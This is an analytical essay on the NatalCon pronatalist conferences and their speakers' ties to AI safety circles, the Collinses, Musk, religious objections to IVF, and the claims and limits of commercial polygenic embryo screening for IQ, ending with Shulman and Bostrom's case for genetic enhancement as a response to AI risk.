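Several speakers cared whose children would be born, though they did not always judge by intelligence. Posobiec told the dinner, "We are not replacing ourselves," and complained that people who "don't share our values" were replacing themselves. At the 2023 conference the author Peachy Keenan had said that conservatives could use their opponents' "visceral hatred of big families" to their advantage. These speakers wanted more conservatives, or more Westerners. Some listeners found this ugly or unpersuasive; one mother of five told the New York Times that it was "very uncompelling" to ask people to have children to annoy liberals. But the preference is closer to the nationalist pronatalism of France after the First World War than to Galton's wish for a larger share of able children.

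The sociologist Karen Guzzo, who appeared with Hagen on Mosley's programme, divides American pronatalists into three groups. Technologists want to use the best available methods to have the best and brightest children. Religious conservatives want people to marry earlier and have more children within marriage, and many object to IVF. A third group fears that immigrants will outnumber "true Americans". She says the groups overlap. Compact's *Can Natalism Be Normal?* (2025) borrows the phrase "tech-trad alliance" for the first two groups together, and the geneticist and blogger Razib Khan gave a talk about this alliance at the conference.

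Sources disagree about how much of the technology industry came to Austin. The Salt Lake Tribune article mentions "Silicon Valley technologists" among the guests, and a local newspaper wrote of growing support from wealthy backers in the industry. An attendee's account, *The Natalism Conference*, flatly denies that the powerful part of the technology right was there. Its author saw some interesting biotech founders, but no leaders and hardly any employees of Andreessen's investment firm, Thiel's Founders Fund, or the defence companies Palantir and Anduril. The author found a gathering of agreeable social conservatives, many of them from think tanks. This is one participant's impression, limited to people the author would recognise, but it is much more specific than the newspapers' descriptions. It suggests that NatalCon is a poor guide to the views of Silicon Valley investors and a better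 guide to those of Dolan and his allies on the right.

The conference met on the Saturday at a hotel belonging to the University of Texas, which prompted complaints that the university had tacitly approved of eugenics. A spokesperson told The Austin Chronicle (*Eugenics Controversy Looms Over Natal Conference at UT’s AT&T Center*) that the law requires a public university to take bookings regardless of viewpoint. The same rule would apply to a conference of population-control campaigners. A private venue may turn groups away, so it would have less of an excuse.

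Dolan had hoped to hold the second conference earlier. In May 2024 he was still talking about a "Natal Conference 2024" on the podcast Hacking State (2024). The second conference took place in March 2025, and it is unclear whether there has been a third.

### Checking the speakers against AI safety institutions

Press reports and attendees' accounts name 25 speakers at the two conferences, not counting Dolan and the guests on the matchmaking panel. The 2023 names come from Bingamon and Thompson, who identify eight of the 16 people then on the speaker list and mention two more only as editors at a magazine of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. The 2025 names come from the newspaper reports, Caplan, *The Natalism Conference*, and The Guardian's *US natalist conference to host race-science promoters and eugenicists* (2025). Some of these people were on the advance programme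 and may not have attended.

| Affiliation or occupation, as reported | Speakers (2025, or both years, unless marked) |
|---|---|
| Conservative think tanks and campaign groups | Jeremy Carl, Terry Schilling, Lyman Stone, Scott Yenor |
| Academic economists | Bryan Caplan, Robin Hanson, Catherine Pakaluk |
| Right-wing media, publishing and commentary | Carl Benjamin, Ben Braddock (2023), Charles Cornish-Dale, Charles Haywood (2023), Peachy Keenan, Jonathan Keeperman, Jack Posobiec, Steve Turley |
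| Writers on genetics, race or intelligence | Edward Dutton (2023), Diana Fleischman, Razib Khan, Jordan Lasker |
| Pronatalist advocates | Malcolm Collins, Simone Collins, Dan Hess |
| Companies | Jonathan Anomaly (embryo screening), Amanda Bradford (a dating app) |
| Classics | Alex Petkas |

A speaker counts as a match if, according to one of these accounts or the speaker's employer, they held a staff post or board seat at an AI safety institution at the time of the conference. Former posts and looser connections count as borderline. No speaker was a match.

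This result is provisional because it relies on descriptions by journalists and fellow guests, who usually gave one affiliation for each speaker. Checking the speakers against the staff and board pages of MIRI and similar institutes would be a stronger test, since those pages could list an advisory role that no reporter mentioned. Half of the 2023 speakers are also missing. The evidence therefore shows only that none of the known speakers is known for a current job at an AI safety institution.

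Hanson is the one borderline case among former affiliations. He is a professor at George Mason University, and his university profile, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists him as a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. The institute, which Bostrom founded, studied threats to humanity's survival in general, with AI prominent among them, so it may or may not fit the definition of an AI safety institution. Hanson couldn't have represented it in Austin because it had already closed. He moderated the housing debate there and was master of ceremonies at the singles' mixer, and neither role involved the institute's work. A critic could still fairly add him to a list of people who have moved in both circles.

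The Guardian identified Jordan Lasker as the writer behind Cremieux, a pseudonymous account that posts about race and IQ. He had been a guest speaker at Manifest, a 2024 conference at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that rationalists use. His link to the rationalist community is through this venue rather than a post at an institute.

Even a complete roster would be limited evidence. If a researcher from an AI safety institute had given a talk in Austin about tax credits, critics could reasonably have asked why the researcher was willing to appear beside Posobiec, but the appearance would not have shown what the institute was for. Caplan appeared beside Posobiec and disagreed with him about nearly everything, including immigration, which Caplan wants more of. A speaker's reputation also does not reveal the subject of the talk. The Guardian describes Lasker as a long-time proponent of eugenics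 who defends widely discredited estimates of national IQ, but according to Caplan, Lasker's talk in Austin was about Mongolia's medals for mothers and their failure to raise the birth rate.

The absence of a match is also limited evidence, because people who share a worldview may go to different events and the names of ordinary ticket holders are not public. Gebru's remark about conferences concerned the TESCREAL movements as a group, so one meeting can't refute it. But critics often cite NatalCon when they describe the Silicon Valley worldview, and the available names link pronatalism far more strongly to the American right, writers on race and embryo screening than to AI safety.

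The conference did have links to embryo screening. Anomaly, now at Herasight, worked at the time for Heliospect, which offered wealthy couples a prediction of their embryos' IQ. About a month before the conference, he said on a podcast that embryo selection could "boost IQ at least a bit, and maybe more in the future". Compact reports that Orchid also sent a representative, who was eager to make a sales pitch. The companies' attendance suggests they expected to find customers there. Among the attendees' accounts, the nearest thing to a discussion of AI is in *The Natalism Conference*, which describes an enjoyable afterparty conversation about fertility and "singulatarianism", one of the seven TESCREAL movements.

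### Malcolm and Simone Collins

The Collinses spoke at both conferences but organised neither, although The Austin Chronicle names them as organisers. *We need more white babies* (2025) more accurately describes them as the movement's de facto spokespeople. By the spring of 2025 they had four children, all by IVF and caesarean section, and Simone was expecting a fifth. She has said she will keep having children until it is no longer medically possible, and that she is willing to die in childbirth. In 2023 the couple were aiming for eight children and hoped each of their descendants would also have eight. If all of them did, the eleventh generation would number about 8.6 billion, more than the world's present population.

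Malcolm and Simone Collins set up the non-profit Pronatalist.org in 2021 with the support of an Estonian technology billionaire, and it received a grant of $482,000. They host a podcast, Based Camp, and say they have founded a religion that holds people responsible for every life they decide not to bring into the world. Hagen warns that much of this is calculated to attract attention. The couple openly say they designed their appearance to do this, including Simone's puritan clothes. The positions they repeat to different audiences may therefore be a better guide to their beliefs than their more startling statements.

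One such position is that some cultures will disappear unless their members have more children. Simone told the podcast Clearer Thinking that poverty and low female education are two of the strongest correlates of high birth rates. She wants to ensure that the groups represented in the future "aren't just impoverished people who don't support women's rights". The couple have also said they want to keep high-ability subcultures from dying out. Simone's reason is unusual for a movement with so many opponents of feminism, and many liberals might share her hope that societies which educate girls will survive. But her position is still selective, because she thinks the wrong cultures are growing and expects children to inherit their parents' outlook, by upbringing or by genes.

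Bingamon and Thompson report that the Collinses describe political leanings and several kinds of intelligence as genetic, and that they have spoken in favour of selecting embryos suited to different professions. The couple screened their own embryos. But Simone said in Austin that the technique is too expensive and too cumbersome, and that "IVF isn't going to move the needle on birth rates".

The historian Emily Merchant thinks that pronatalism serves as a vehicle for eugenics. By Simone's own account, the Collinses want more births for one reason and selected births for another, so one can't defend them by saying that they promote embryo selection only to get more babies. This doesn't prove Merchant right, since a person can hold both views without using one to covertly promote the other, but it does mean that the Collinses value selection for its own sake.

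They say that they oppose racism and want to preserve racial diversity. White nationalists are still drawn to their movement, and Malcolm told Hagen that he would rather have them come to his conference and "change how they see the world" than keep them out. When she asked how he knew that anyone had changed, he answered that they were at least saying different things in public. He added that perhaps they had only learned that what they used to say was no longer cool on the right, and that this was fine with him too. His answer is candid but not reassuring, because he could not tell a convert from someone who had only learned what not to say.

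Malcolm has described himself on the Effective Altruism Forum as a long-time effective altruist. Students for Life's *Meet pronatalists the people who have figured out having kids is good* (2023), by an anti-abortion organisation with no stake in the argument about AI, reports that pronatalists present their view as "the next logical step" from effective altruism and longtermism. These statements are good evidence of how the Collinses see themselves and whom they wanted to persuade, but weaker evidence about effective altruism, which has no membership test and whose forum anyone may join. Pronatalists can call their view the next step from effective altruism without other effective altruists accepting it.

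Malcolm warns that AI will kill everyone unless human cognitive ability improves. This gives the couple a motive for embryo selection that most speakers at NatalCon lack but some people in the rationalist community share.

### Elon Musk

Musk has been warning about birth rates for years. "If people don't have more children, civilization is going to crumble," he told the Wall Street Journal in December 2021. In April 2024, Lasker wrote on X that below-replacement fertility was the biggest problem of our time, and Musk replied "Yes". That November, Musk reposted another of Lasker's comments, adding that with rare exceptions all countries were heading for "population collapse". Guzzo, who studies fertility, complains that people who are good at mathematics tend to assume they are good at demography, and recalls that Musk once projected a population down to zero.

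In those statements Musk talks about the number of births and says nothing about who the parents should be. The evidence that he also cares about the parents' intelligence is more indirect. An anonymous source who had worked with him for several years told Insider that Musk was "very serious about the idea that your wealth is directly linked to your IQ" and wanted all the rich men he knew to have as many children as possible. If this one person's recollection is accurate, it describes a crude form of selective pronatalism that treats wealth as a measure of intelligence. Guzzo calls another of his ideas, that caesarean sections allow babies to have bigger brains, "utterly bonkers", because a baby's skull bones are not fully fused and can shift during birth.

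Musk did not speak at NatalCon, though the organisers invited him and said his advocacy had inspired the event. They put one of his posts on the conference's home page: "If birth rates continue to plummet, human civilization will end." By itself, the post shows only what Musk believes, but the organisers' decision to introduce their conference with it also shows what they wanted the conference to stand for.

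His relationship to AI safety has changed several times. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and he left its board in 2018. In 2023 he signed the pause letter and founded xAI. He has described AI as dangerous throughout.

Musk presents both of his causes as matters of civilisation's survival. Insider went further and traced the natalist movement to longtermism, partly because Musk had praised MacAskill's book. That may be true of Musk, and the Collinses use similar language. It doesn't fit Dolan, who drew on a television documentary and, through Gorham, on Musk's warnings, or the Catholics, who had large families long before MacAskill's work. The two causes can also conflict. Guzzo points out that automation and AI may reduce an economy's need for workers, which would make a shrinking workforce less of a threat. Anyone who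 expects AI to do most jobs within a few decades has to explain why a future shortage of workers is an emergency, or argue for more births on non-economic grounds.

Hagen found that many religious pronatalists disapprove of how Musk has built his family, with children by several women, but want his support anyway because he is rich, powerful and the cause's "biggest beacon". Their tolerance shows that the alliance needs little agreement. Their enthusiasm for Musk does not mean that they share his interest in technology.

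### Pronatalists who reject genetic selection

Many pronatalists object to embryo screening as strongly as any bioethicist. Those who believe that life begins at conception consider any IVF that involves destroying embryos wrong, and Guzzo reports that some religious groups are campaigning against IVF. Students for Life calls the wish to preserve shrinking cultures "noble" but says that the movement fails to recognise the dignity of the person at every stage of development. On this view, discarding an embryo because of its predicted IQ is no different from discarding it because it has Tay-Sachs disease. The objection is therefore broader than the charge of eugenics, and a secular critic who accepts screening for fatal diseases can't make it.

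A second religious objection concerns what medicine is for. MercatorNet's *The pronatalism of Silicon Valley* contrasts fertility care that heals and works with a woman's body with what it calls "embryonic optimisation". Treating blocked fallopian tubes helps a couple to have a child, whereas a service such as Orchid's helps them to choose which child to have. People who hold this view can want a much higher birth rate and still regard the embryo companies as irrelevant to that goal. Pakaluk, the Catholic economist on the 2025 programme, studies college-educated women with five or more children, and she hopes that more freedom for religious communities will moderately raise the birth rate. She told Catholic News Agency that she wanted people at the conference to "appreciate the limits of policy".

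Keenan raised a different difficulty in Austin. She told the audience that if parents had been able to screen their children genetically, virtually nobody in the room would exist, because their parents would have picked healthier, better-looking and cleverer siblings instead. Caplan replied in his account of the conference that nobody in the room would exist either if their fathers had crossed their legs one extra time before conception. He was alluding to the non-identity problem. Parents who choose one embryo over another change which child is born rather than improving any child, as do parents who wait a month to conceive.

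Caplan is right that Keenan's observation can't by itself make selection wrong, because then postponing having a baby would be wrong too. But he underrates her point, because parents who wait a month have not compared two possible children and rejected one for being less clever. Someone may reasonably care about that comparison, and about how it affects what parents expect of the child they chose, without thinking that it harms anybody who might have existed.

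He addressed his other argument to the journalists who questioned him about eugenics. Anyone who is pro-choice, he wrote, should not object to embryo selection, and the principle to defend is that "individuals, not government, control their own reproduction". This is the basic position of liberal eugenics. It would not persuade Students for Life, which is not pro-choice. Pro-choice people need not fully accept it either, because the usual argument for abortion rights is that a woman may decide what happens inside her body, and an embryo in a laboratory dish is outside it. A person could defend abortion rights and still want rules for embryo selection, as many European governments do.

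Advocates of higher birth rates also disagree about whether screening would lead to more babies. Caplan began to wonder about this during Keenan's talk and concluded from survey evidence that genetic screening would be "highly pro-natal". He presumably meant that people would have more children if they could be surer of how the children would turn out. Simone Collins, who has been through IVF repeatedly, thinks the expense and the hormone injections will keep the numbers small. Her prediction is the safer one at present prices, because it is based on the actual procedure, which survey respondents don't have to pay for or undergo.

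The alliance has so far survived by not pressing these questions. According to *The Natalism Conference*, speakers in Austin made passive-aggressive jabs about biotechnology but avoided open debate. Its author thinks the traditionalists underestimate how much technologists hate anyone who would criminalize reproductive technologies. Both camps can applaud a speech about low birth rates, but a law protecting embryos from conception would end much of Orchid's and Herasight's business.

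## What embryo-screening companies sell and how much it can change

At NatalCon, supporters and opponents of embryo screening argued about whether parents should use it and said little about what it can do. Couples who use it today choose among the embryos they have, usually about five. Published estimates of the average gain in the child's IQ range from 2.5 to nine points. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different numbers of embryos, use polygenic scores of different accuracy, and measure intelligence in different ways. A short formula shows how much each factor contributes.

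### From egg collection to transfer

A couple who have their embryos scored go through these steps:

1. The woman takes hormones for several weeks so that many eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects them in a minor operation, and an embryologist fertilises them.
2. The embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo, often only five to ten, from the part that would become the placenta.
3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, either at selected positions (genotyping) or across the whole genome (sequencing).
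4. Software calculates the polygenic scores. For each variant associated with a trait, it counts the embryo's copies, multiplies the count by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from genome-wide association studies, in which researchers compare the DNA and the traits of hundreds of thousands of adults.
5. The company ranks the embryos, either on one trait or on an index that combines many diseases.
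6. The parents choose an embryo and a doctor transfers it to the womb. If it does not implant, they go on to another.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) states that one IVF cycle usually yields three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five.

No child chosen by polygenic score is old enough to have taken an adult IQ test or to have developed most of the diseases companies screen for. Researchers therefore test the scores on pairs of adult siblings, treating each pair as embryos to choose between and checking whether the sibling with the better score turned out healthier or more intelligent. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* did this for diabetes, cancer and heart disease with 11,883 pairs, and reported a lower risk of every disease tested. The method is reasonable, but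 it assumes that a score that works for people born decades ago will also work for people who grow up decades from now.

### The companies and their prices

In 2021, Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with polygenic scores, and Orchid entered the market in 2023. Both scored embryos for disease but refused to predict traits such as height or IQ. Nucleus began predicting such traits in June 2025, and Herasight followed a month later. The fullest comparison of the services is Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of the best-known writers in the rationalist community. He calls trait prediction a trivial extension of technology that embryo-screening companies already had.

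| Company | What it scores | Intelligence | Price in mid-2025 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Common diseases, combined in an "embryo health score" | Declines | $3,250 for five embryos | Selling |
| Orchid | Common diseases, and new mutations that can cause autism or developmental disorders | Declines | — | Selling |
| Nucleus | About 2,000 hereditary diseases, height, body mass index, eye and hair colour | Offers | $9,249 | Selling, and contesting an advertising ruling |
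| Herasight | 17 common diseases, longevity, height, body mass index | Offers | $53,250 | Selling |
| Heliospect | IQ | Offered | — | Probably now Herasight |

Live Science (2026) named the first four as current sellers in February, and in December CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* described Nucleus as still offering predictions of intelligence. Live Science did not name Heliospect, which was the subject of an undercover investigation. Jonathan Anomaly worked for Heliospect in 2023, and Alexander says he joined Herasight at a very early stage, so Heliospect and Herasight are probably one business under successive names.

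Genomic Prediction refused to score intelligence, but its customers could still get an IQ prediction by forwarding their raw data to Nucleus under a partnership between the two companies.

Herasight charged about 16 times as much as Genomic Prediction, on top of roughly $15,000 for IVF in the United States. In mid-2025, Nucleus claimed that its IQ score offered a gain of about one point, and Herasight claimed about six for its own. By those figures, customers of both companies paid around $9,000 per claimed point.

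The companies also criticise one another's accuracy. Herasight complained that Genomic Prediction advertises results from unrelated people instead of siblings, and that Orchid's Alzheimer's predictor looks better than it is because it includes age. It criticised Nucleus most harshly, for implying that a 12-variant score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) explained 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in the condition. The leading published score uses 2.3 million variants and explains about 1 per cent. These accusations come from a competitor, and Alexander acknowledges that Herasight asked him to write about its work and that he has used both its service and Orchid's on his own embryos. But the ADHD criticism is hard to rebut, because a score based on 12 variants should not explain more of the variation than one based on millions.

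Disease screening can still be worth something to a couple. Genomic Prediction estimates that choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five reduces the chance of type 2 diabetes from about 30 per cent to about 20. But for rare diseases, a large cut in relative risk makes little difference to the actual chance of disease. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's ethics opinion *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) gives the example of type 1 diabetes, where a 35 per cent cut in relative risk lowers the actual chance by only 0.12 percentage points. More than 800 couples would have to select against the disease to prevent one case.

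### Calculating the gain in IQ

The gain from screening is the expected difference between the child who grows from the top-scoring embryo and the average of all the couple's embryos. That average is also what they would expect if they picked an embryo at random. The formula is:

gain = E(n) × SD × √(R²/2)

SD is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ. R² is the share of the trait's variation across a whole population that the score explains. E(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where n is the number of embryos. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

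The formula halves R² because a couple can choose only among their own embryos, and siblings differ less than strangers do. If parents pair up without regard to their scores, the average of two parents' scores has half the variance of one person's score, so differences between families account for half of the variance among children. The other half arises within families, because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA. Real embryos follow this pattern in *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping*, where the scores of embryos from one couple centre on the parents' average and some fall above or below both parents.

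A couple might have five embryos and use a score that explains 5 per cent of the variation in IQ. Half of 0.05 is 0.025, and its square root is 0.158. Multiplying by 15 gives 2.37 points, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos. Multiplying that by 1.16 gives a gain of about 2.8 points.

By the same formula, a larger gain of nine points from ten embryos would require an R² of about 0.30. The required R² is about 0.21 with twenty embryos and about 0.53 with five. Each additional embryo adds less than the last, so going from ten to a hundred raises the gain by only 63 per cent. The gain is proportional to the square root of R², so a company has to quadruple R² to double the gain.

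### Why the published figures differ

Karavani and colleagues made the first serious estimate with real genetic data. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had sat cognitive tests, paired them at random into 500 virtual couples and simulated each couple's embryos. Their best genetic score explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ. The top embryo's predicted IQ was above the average by about three points with ten embryos and about 2.5 points with five.

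Herasight's figures come from a different analysis, reported in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* (2025). Among 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British research database, a sibling whose polygenic score was one standard deviation higher did 0.355 standard deviations better on a reasoning test. Using 0.355 in place of the square root of R² in the formula gives an R² of about 0.13 and a gain of 4.4 points from five embryos.

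The preprint then corrects for noise in the Biobank test, which raises the figure. The test takes only a few minutes, so a person's result depends partly on luck and on how they felt that day, and this hides some of the score's connection with underlying ability. With this correction and another 736 pairs of American children, the preprint puts the coefficient at 0.448. R² is then 0.20, and the gain is 5.5 points from five embryos, 7.3 from ten and 8.9 from twenty.

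This agrees well with Herasight's online calculator, which in 2025 showed Alexander a gain of 5.9 points from five embryos and up to nine from twenty. A later version gave 5.3 points for five embryos. The widely quoted nine points therefore assumes twenty embryos, which would take a couple about four cycles of IVF at the typical yield.

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports a still larger figure from Nucleus, whose new model, presented in September, predicts a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Few couples would otherwise have picked the lowest, so the useful comparison is with the average embryo, and Nucleus puts that gain at 7.2 points. The company says its model explains about 19 per cent of the variation in IQ, and with that value the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points.

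| Claimed IQ points | Number of embryos | Comparison with the top embryo | R² the claim requires | Gain from five embryos at that R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Karavani and colleagues) | 5 | Average embryo | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 5.9 (Herasight) | 5 | Average embryo | 0.23 | 5.9 |
| 9 (Herasight) | 20 | Average embryo | 0.21 | 5.6 |
| 7.2 (Nucleus, in Radar Digital) | 10 | Average embryo | 0.19 | 5.4 |
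| 14.3 (Nucleus, in Radar Digital) | 10 | Lowest embryo | 0.19 | 5.4 |

When every claim is put in terms of choosing among five embryos and comparing the result with the average sibling, the two companies nearly agree, and both claim about twice the gain that Karavani and colleagues found in 2019. Part of the difference comes from a correction for the unreliability of short tests, which the 2019 estimate did not include. Without that correction, Herasight's gain is 4.4 points, compared with 2.5 in the 2019 estimate. The correction is sound in principle, since parents presumably care about their child's ability rather than a few minutes' performance on one test, but its size depends on how unreliable the test is.

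The remaining improvement is plausible, although it came sooner than expected. Karavani and colleagues calculated that a gain of about seven points from ten embryos would need a genetic study of some ten million people, and no study of cognition has come near that size. They also expected better statistical methods to help, for instance by combining data on intelligence with data on schooling. Outsiders can't easily tell how Herasight achieved the improvement, because the company treats how it builds its score as a trade secret. Alexander is reassured by the involvement of Alex Young, a geneticist whom all sides had cited as an authority on misleading scores. But Young had been working with Herasight, so although his endorsement is informed, it isn't independent.

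An average gain is also a poor guide to what one couple will get. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a score as accurate as Nucleus claims would identify the sibling with the higher IQ in about 64 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found that the company's evidence did not show that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. The finding is compatible with an average gain of seven points, because a method can do better than chance on average and still often choose the wrong embryo.

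Even a genetic score that explains about a quarter of the variation in height often fails to identify the tallest sibling. Karavani and colleagues examined 28 large families whose children were all adults. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the sibling average in five.

Much larger estimates in this debate depend on much better scores. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2014 paper on embryo selection, which Émile Torres quoted against Bostrom, assumed a score that captured everything heritable about intelligence. With such a score and a heritability of 0.6, the formula gives about 13 points for the best of ten embryos. The paper's figure of up to 130 points also required repeated rounds of selection, which no clinic can carry out.

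### What reduces the gain

The most immediate constraint is the number of embryos a couple has. With Herasight's corrected score, the gain falls from 5.5 points with five embryos to 4.0 with three, 2.7 with two and zero with one. Older women have fewer usable embryos, since about 35 per cent have the wrong number of chromosomes when the woman is 35 and about 60 per cent when she is 40. Many IVF patients are therefore choosing from fewer than five. The top embryo may also fail to implant, and the second best of five has an expected advantage of only 2.3 points.

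Scores are often less accurate within a family than in the population. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by Karavani's colleagues, explains that a score predicts partly by detecting a person's ancestry, or the kind of home that parents with certain genes create. Siblings share both, so neither helps tell them apart. The geneticist Sasha Gusev writes in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that the loss of accuracy is small for most traits but often substantial for cognitive and behavioural ones. Herasight's score does well by this standard, keeping 88 per cent of its strength among siblings. Alexander estimates that Genomic Prediction's disease scores lose about a quarter of their ability to reduce risk.

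Gusev adds that people tend to have children with partners who resemble them. If partners choose each other for a heritable trait, their children will be more alike genetically, leaving less variation to select from than the formula assumes.

The scores also work best for people of European descent, who make up most of the databases. Herasight's IQ score kept only 64 per cent of its correlation with ability among African American children. An African American couple with five embryos could therefore expect to gain about 3.5 IQ points, compared with 5.5 for a white couple. Herasight estimates that selecting among five embryos cuts the relative risk of diabetes by 47 per cent in a European family and 29 per cent in an African one. Unless the databases improve, widespread use would, regardless of intent, give white families the largest advantage.

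Choosing for one trait can change others, because a single variant often affects several. Karavani and colleagues note that variants associated with higher IQ tend to lower the risk of most psychiatric disorders but raise the risk of autism and anorexia. Alexander replies that parents whose child got into Harvard would not be upset about a slightly higher risk of anorexia, so they need not object to the same trade when they select embryos. This argument is persuasive when the side effect is small and known, but less so when nobody has measured it, since it could be serious. Farmers who bred dairy cattle and broiler chickens for production ended up with serious health problems in their animals.

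Few parents would choose an embryo on IQ alone, and selecting for other traits as well reduces the gain in IQ. If a couple give equal weight to two traits with unrelated scores, the gain in each is 71 per cent of what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. With four such traits, it is half. A couple who want a clever, tall child with a low risk of heart disease and cancer can therefore expect less than three of the 5.5 IQ points.

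### What the professional societies recommend

The main genetics and fertility societies advise against clinical use of polygenic embryo screening, even for disease. The European Society of Human Genetics (ESHG) called the practice unproven and unethical at the end of 2021. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) supports that position and objects that the range around any individual prediction is too wide for the prediction to be reliable. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) concluded that the test is "not recommended for clinical use" (Medical Xpress, 2024). In its own statement, the college said that standards for polygenic testing were very new even for adults and did not exist for embryos.

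ASRM reached the same view in December 2025. It said that clinics should not offer polygenic screening as a service, and that anyone who performs it should do so as research supervised by an ethics board. It also warned that couples may go through extra IVF cycles in search of a better embryo, or reject so many embryos that they end up without a child.

Alexander finds the societies' statements vague and condescending, and thinks they dwell on the obvious point that a high score does not guarantee a disease. His complaint has some force, because doctors use many imperfect predictions, and a couple already having IVF must choose an embryo somehow. If two embryos are equally likely to implant, an uncertain reduction in diabetes risk is a better reason to choose one than its appearance under a microscope. The societies' case is much stronger for a fertile couple who would undergo hormone treatment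 and surgery only to get a score.

On intelligence, ASRM says that trait selection is outside the scope of reproductive medicine and that nobody should use the test for it. Its opinion does not assess how well an embryo's IQ score works, so a couple considering Nucleus or Herasight will find no professional estimate of the gain, and most of the available numbers come from the sellers.

None of this guidance has the force of law. Much of Europe permits embryo testing only where the risk of a serious condition is high, and China and Israel rule out selection for traits. Karavani and colleagues reported in 2019 that the United States left these decisions to clinics and customers, and suggested that regulators might at least supervise what companies advertise. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) finds that polygenic screening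 is still not standard care in fertility clinics.

### The effect on a population

No official count exists of children born after polygenic screening, so any estimate of their effect on a population has to start with a guess. Suppose 1,000 American babies a year come from embryos chosen for IQ alone, with the full 5.5-point gain. The country has about 3.6 million births a year, so these children would be one in 3,600. They would raise the average IQ of their generation by about 0.0015 points.

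That guess could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. The number of IVF births sets a firmer limit. Alexander puts it at 2 to 3 per cent of American births, or about 90,000 babies a year. If all their parents chose among five embryos by predicted IQ, the national average would rise by 0.14 points. Raising it by one point would require the parents of about 650,000 babies a year to do the same, which is seven times the current number of IVF births.

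Some people might care more about the number of exceptional people than about the average. If the parents are typical of the population, a gain of 5.5 points raises a child's chance of an IQ above 145 from about 1.4 in 1,000 to about 3.4 in 1,000. With 1,000 screened babies a year, that adds two such people to the nearly 5,000 born in the country each year who would reach that level anyway. The real customers are probably not typical, and more of their children would pass the threshold with or without screening.

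Embryo selection also leaves the number of children each couple has unchanged. It affects which genetic variants the parents pass on, whereas Galton wanted some families to have more children than others.

The claim that embryo-screening companies are altering the gene pool is therefore wrong at any scale IVF can now reach. It could become true if most couples stopped conceiving naturally, or if laboratories learned to make large numbers of eggs from skin cells.

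A charge about intentions can hold even if the gene pool doesn't change. The American sterilisation programme probably reached too small a share of the population to change its inherited traits much either. Its coercion was wrong regardless, and the people who ran it made their aims clear in writing. Supporters of embryo screening have varied aims, which appear in the same documents that describe the product. Nucleus's slogan, "Have your best baby", is aimed at couples and makes no promise about society. Alexander wants healthier children of his own, but he also writes that the technology could close half the IQ gap between poor and middle-income countries, and that governments should be begging people to use it.

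## The argument for genetic enhancement as a response to AI risk

Some people who fear advanced AI want a much larger gain in intelligence than the five or six IQ points that Herasight offers, which would not turn an ordinary child into a leading mathematician. They believe that today's researchers cannot make superhuman AI safe, that far more intelligent people could, and that genetic technology is the best way to get such people. This argument is more closely connected to AI safety than anything the companies say, because a research fellow at MIRI helped work out the technique behind its largest figures.

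### Shulman and Bostrom's forecast

In "Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement" (2014), Carl Shulman, the MIRI fellow, and Nick Bostrom asked how much a couple could gain by choosing among their embryos if geneticists knew all the common variants that influence intelligence. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they simulated ten million couples and assumed that the IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That corresponds to a polygenic score that explains half of the variation in IQ, whereas Nucleus claims 19 per cent for its model. Bostrom repeated the results in his book *Superintelligence* the same year.

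| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Under 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Under 130 |

The last two gains would take over a century if each generation had to grow up first. In 2009 Shulman described a way around this, which he called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, extract stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, cross them to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Each round might take six months, so ten generations would take a few years. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the production of eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the children would be less closely related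 to their parents than usual and more closely related to one another, and that the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

The bioethicist Robert Sparrow called the same procedure "in vitro eugenics". His abstract, which *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* reproduces, defines the term as "the deliberate breeding of human beings in vitro". The description fits iterated selection better than it fits Orchid's service, because most of the selection would be among embryos that nobody meant to raise.

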